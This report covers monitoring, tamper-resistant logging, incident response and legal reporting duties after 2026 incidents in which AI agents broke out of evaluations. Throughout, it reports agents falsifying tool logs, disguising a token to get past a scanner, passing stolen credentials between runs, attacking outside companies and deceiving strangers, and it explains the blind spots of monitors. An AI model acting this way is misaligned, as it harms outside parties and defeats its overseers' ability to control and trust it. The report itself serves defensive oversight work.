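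Links between runs are the easiest of these to lose. If every login, file and subagent carries the identifier of the run that created it, investigators can see that one run wrote to a folder and another read it. When many runs share a login, as they did at OpenAI, the service can't distinguish them. OpenAI says its original controls were meant to address poor attribution of network actions, among other risks, but the shared login made attribution harder.

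OpenAI is now setting a common minimum for logging across its research systems, covering identity, networks and the control plane (the software that starts and configures machines). It is also adding sensors on host machines and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch. A decoy password can produce very few false alarms in ordinary research, but it needs more careful placement in a hacking test, because an agent told to search for passwords may pick it up while following its instructions.

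### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own tool records, so the log should be stored on a system that agents can't change. A collector outside the sandbox can accept new entries but block edits and deletions.

Developers can also use a hash chain to reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the previous one. Anyone who alters entry 500 of 1,880 must recompute the hashes in the 1,380 entries that follow to hide the change, but a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere will still expose it.

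A hash chain protects an entry only after the collector has received it. If an agent controls the program that reports a command's output, it can send false output, which the chain will then preserve. Running the evaluation software outside the sandbox, as AISI's Inspect does, gives testers a reliable record of the model's requests, but the responses still come from a machine the agent may control.

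Records from other infrastructure can expose such a falsehood. Suppose a transcript shows 40 connections to outside addresses, but the firewall recorded 43 from the same run. The extra three may come from a background program, an unlogged subagent or something the agent concealed. If the firewall recorded only 37, the agent may have invented some results, or the firewall's log may have gaps. Either way, investigators can examine a few connections instead of the whole run.

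Transcripts can also help explain alerts. The login alert on 19 July meant little until OpenAI's responders connected it to a hacking evaluation, and a transcript can supply that kind of context. But the transcript and the alert log must be independent, so that an agent with one stolen login can't falsify both.

Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are found months later. Anthropic, for example, found its January incident in August. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models. Its signatories accept that evidence is often scattered and may disappear before anyone notices an incident, and they commit to keeping incident documentation for at least five years.

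### Single actions, whole runs and groups

A monitor that checks one action at a time can block an action before it takes effect. But such a monitor could easily have missed OpenAI's long-running model disguising its login token to get past a scanner, because each step looked like ordinary text handling. Only a reviewer who knew about the scanner's earlier block would see that the model was getting around the scanner.

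After this and other episodes, OpenAI built a trajectory monitor, which reads an agent's whole run and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user is a good judge of what the task required, but also wants it finished and may not know which boundaries matter to the security team.

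Over a run of 1,880 actions, about as long as the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor that reread the whole run so far after each action would read about 940 times as much as one that read each action once. Checking every 50 actions would cut this to about 20 times as much, but the agent would take an average of about 25 more actions before the monitor saw an unwanted one. Replacing earlier steps with summaries would reduce the reading further, but a summary that repeated the agent's claim to be in a simulation could mislead the monitor just as the full reasoning did.

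A monitor that reads a whole run can still miss a plan split across runs. In July, the agent that first extracted internal data from Hugging Face shared a production credential on the message board. An agent in a separate evaluation then used it to obtain credentials for cloud storage. Someone reading only the second transcript would not know where the production credential came from.

| Level | What the monitor reads | What it can stop | Main blind spot |
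|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | The proposed action and some context | That action, before it runs | Harmless-looking steps with a harmful result |
| Whole run | Everything the agent has done so far | The rest of the run | Work divided between runs |
| Group | Links between many runs | Every run involved | Cooperation through channels nobody logs |

A group monitor can detect unauthorised coordination better by looking for a folder, account, password or other object that one run created and an unrelated run used than by counting messages, because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a trigger for escalation. Such coordination would be harder to spot at AISI, where the agents found one another's messages on GitHub, outside the tester's own systems.

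OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer monitor that works in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence. The first stage doesn't depend on written reasoning, which is an advantage as models write less of it. Outside testers usually can't copy this design because they have no access to the model's internals.

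The investigators never see cases that the first-stage classifiers miss. If the classifiers catch 90 per cent of real cases and the investigators recognise 90 per cent of those, the system catches 81 per cent. OpenAI has not published the actual rate for either stage.

### Public tools for reading transcripts and auditing models

Testers without their own monitoring teams can use public software, although the best-known tools do quite different jobs.

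- **Inspect** saves a detailed log of each evaluation it runs. It can also hold a tool call until a person or a rule approves it, so testers can use it to intervene in a live run. A companion tool, Inspect Scout, runs automated checks over large collections of transcripts.
- **Docent**, from the research laboratory Transluce, helps people search transcripts they already have. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and the software finds and groups examples.
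- **Petri**, which Anthropic released as open-source software, creates new transcripts by having an auditor model stage situations for the model under test. A judge model scores the result.

Petri is therefore useful before a release and Docent after a run. Neither can stop an agent that is attacking a real company.

### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

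An agent could therefore continue for an hour after a serious alert. The hour starts when the monitor detects the activity, which may be some time after the agent began it. For the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

There would have been less time to intervene at Hugging Face. A server there first returned internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, and agents posted the resulting credentials to their message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. A notification that met OpenAI's goal could have arrived too late to prevent that post. But agents did not run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, so a pause within the hour could still have prevented most of the damage, provided it covered every agent that could read the board.

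Under the rule, a run also can't continue while staff are unsure whether an alarm is false. To let the June run continue, responders would have had to show that its alarm was false, but the alarm was correct. The rule helps only if the alert is severe enough to page someone, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published its technical report.

When Anthropic's new live monitor flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, without waiting for a human decision. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and to end any run that exceeds that scope. AISI plans monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation, but has not said which actions it will block.

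For hacking tests, stopping first is the better default, because a false alarm wastes only one run, which the tester can repeat, while a stranger may lose a database if staff hesitate for half an hour. Stopping first is harder to justify for a large training run, where each interruption wastes more work. As a compromise, OpenAI is building a system that will end evaluations if paged staff do not respond within a short time.

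Ending the visible runs may not be enough to contain an incident. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board folders in the package service and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic. Agents had also left behind signing keys that a different model later used.

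To stop an agent completely, responders have to deal with copies of the model, subagents, stolen logins and anything stored for other agents to find. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Responders should copy the affected storage before wiping it, since it may hold the only record of what agents told one another.

### Coverage of training and internal research

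Before July, OpenAI focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the requirement covers every use with tools.

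OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models. A developer with a fixed supply of computing could therefore run about 17 per cent fewer agents. That loss is real but modest compared with OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

A capability threshold for monitoring still leaves out older and smaller models. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company has since surpassed several times. Access to tools and networks may be a better basis for deciding what to monitor. OpenAI says it eventually aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools.

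Monitors used in training need a different design. If an alarm ends an episode and the model loses its reward, the model may learn to avoid alarms instead of misconduct. Anthropic modified its live monitor for training environments to avoid creating this incentive, but it has not explained how. One option is to remove flagged episodes from training, so that they neither reward nor punish the model, but then the model would learn nothing from being caught.

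### Staff workload and drills

Covering one position around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, because a week has 168 hours. Holidays and illness increase that number.

Alarms also form queues. Suppose one responder spends 30 minutes on each alarm and alarms arrive at random. If an average of one arrives each hour, the average wait is about 15 minutes. At 1.8 an hour, the responder is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait is two and a quarter hours, far beyond OpenAI's limit. A developer that adds monitors without reducing false alarms or hiring responders could therefore respond more slowly to real incidents.

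Drills would test whether the arrangement works. Testers could stage a harmless escape at three on a Sunday morning, without warning the people on call, and measure the time until every process had stopped. The drill should include a login that staff must cancel and a second run that has copied something from the first. Developers would learn more from the slow steps in each drill than from the pass rate, because passing a few drills is weak evidence. OpenAI is adding automated probes of its technical controls, but its published plan does not mention unannounced drills for staff.

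### What the law requires developers to report

Developers chose when to publish most of what is known about the 2026 incidents. Three sets of rules can require them to report incidents to a government, but none covers every serious anomaly.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |
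| Main deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Does it cover unreleased models? | Yes | Yes, if the developer builds or runs them at least partly in New York | Probably not during research and testing |

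The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. Incident reports must even state whether the incident involved internal use. What limits the duty is the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm:

1. death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or from their alteration or theft;
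2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
3. death or injury caused by loss of control of a model.

The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, and it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

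The Hugging Face attack resembled the conduct the law is aimed at, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that had evaded its developer's control. But nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on anything like the required scale, so only the fourth category could apply. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. The agents also falsified records to mislead an automated scorer. It is less clear whether a scorer counts as a control or monitor, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is a good case that both are true, but a developer could argue otherwise.

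AISI's incident fits less well, because the fourth category covers only deception against the model's developer, and Mythos 5 created false identities to deceive strangers. Anthropic's investigators found no attempt at concealment in the company's own incidents, so those probably fall outside the category too. On this reading, a model could break into several companies during a test without triggering a duty to report, as long as it was open about doing so and the damage stayed limited.

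New York's definition is almost identical. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, confirms that the governor has signed it. The main difference is how quickly developers must report. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

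Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These could alert officials to a problem before it became a reportable incident, but the developer decides what its assessments examine. The public will see little of either kind of report, because both laws keep the reports confidential and provide only for anonymised annual summaries. California lets members of the public report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

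### Unreleased models under EU rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for its signatories, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates on unresolved cases every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

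OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. But the Act may not cover the prototype that led the attack, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the policy institute CEP, Küsters points to this exclusion and to the link between Article 55 and market access.

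The exclusion does not cover everything a company keeps in-house. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a general-purpose model can come under the Act when a provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service internally. A separate exception covers models that providers develop and use solely for scientific research, but the paper interprets it narrowly. A prototype under study by a few researchers probably remains outside the Act, but a model that does a company's everyday coding may not.

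GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the Hugging Face case because some of the attacking agents ran on it and OpenAI also sells it. OpenAI had switched off Sol's safeguards, but this probably doesn't make it a separate model, because the code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. If Sol was already on the European market in July, the argument for reporting its part in the break-in is much stronger than the argument for reporting the prototype's.

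OpenAI has filed a report about the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed this in September but would not say when the report arrived or which obligation it fell under. The Next Web notes that the code has no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no demonstrable harm. Outside researchers found the wiki activity, so even a strict deadline would have depended on someone outside the company noticing it first.

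The Commission can now fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. A developer that fears a fine or a lawsuit has a reason to interpret an ambiguous duty narrowly.

The largest gap in reporting is near misses. The code calls for data on them only in reports on actual incidents. A maintainer refused to approve Mythos 5's malicious code, which may have kept AISI's most alarming case below the reporting threshold. The Next Web reported in August that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a broader duty for companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Full publication could expose private data and working attack methods,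 so confidential reports to a regulator would be a safer first step. New York's new office could take that step without another law, because the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency.
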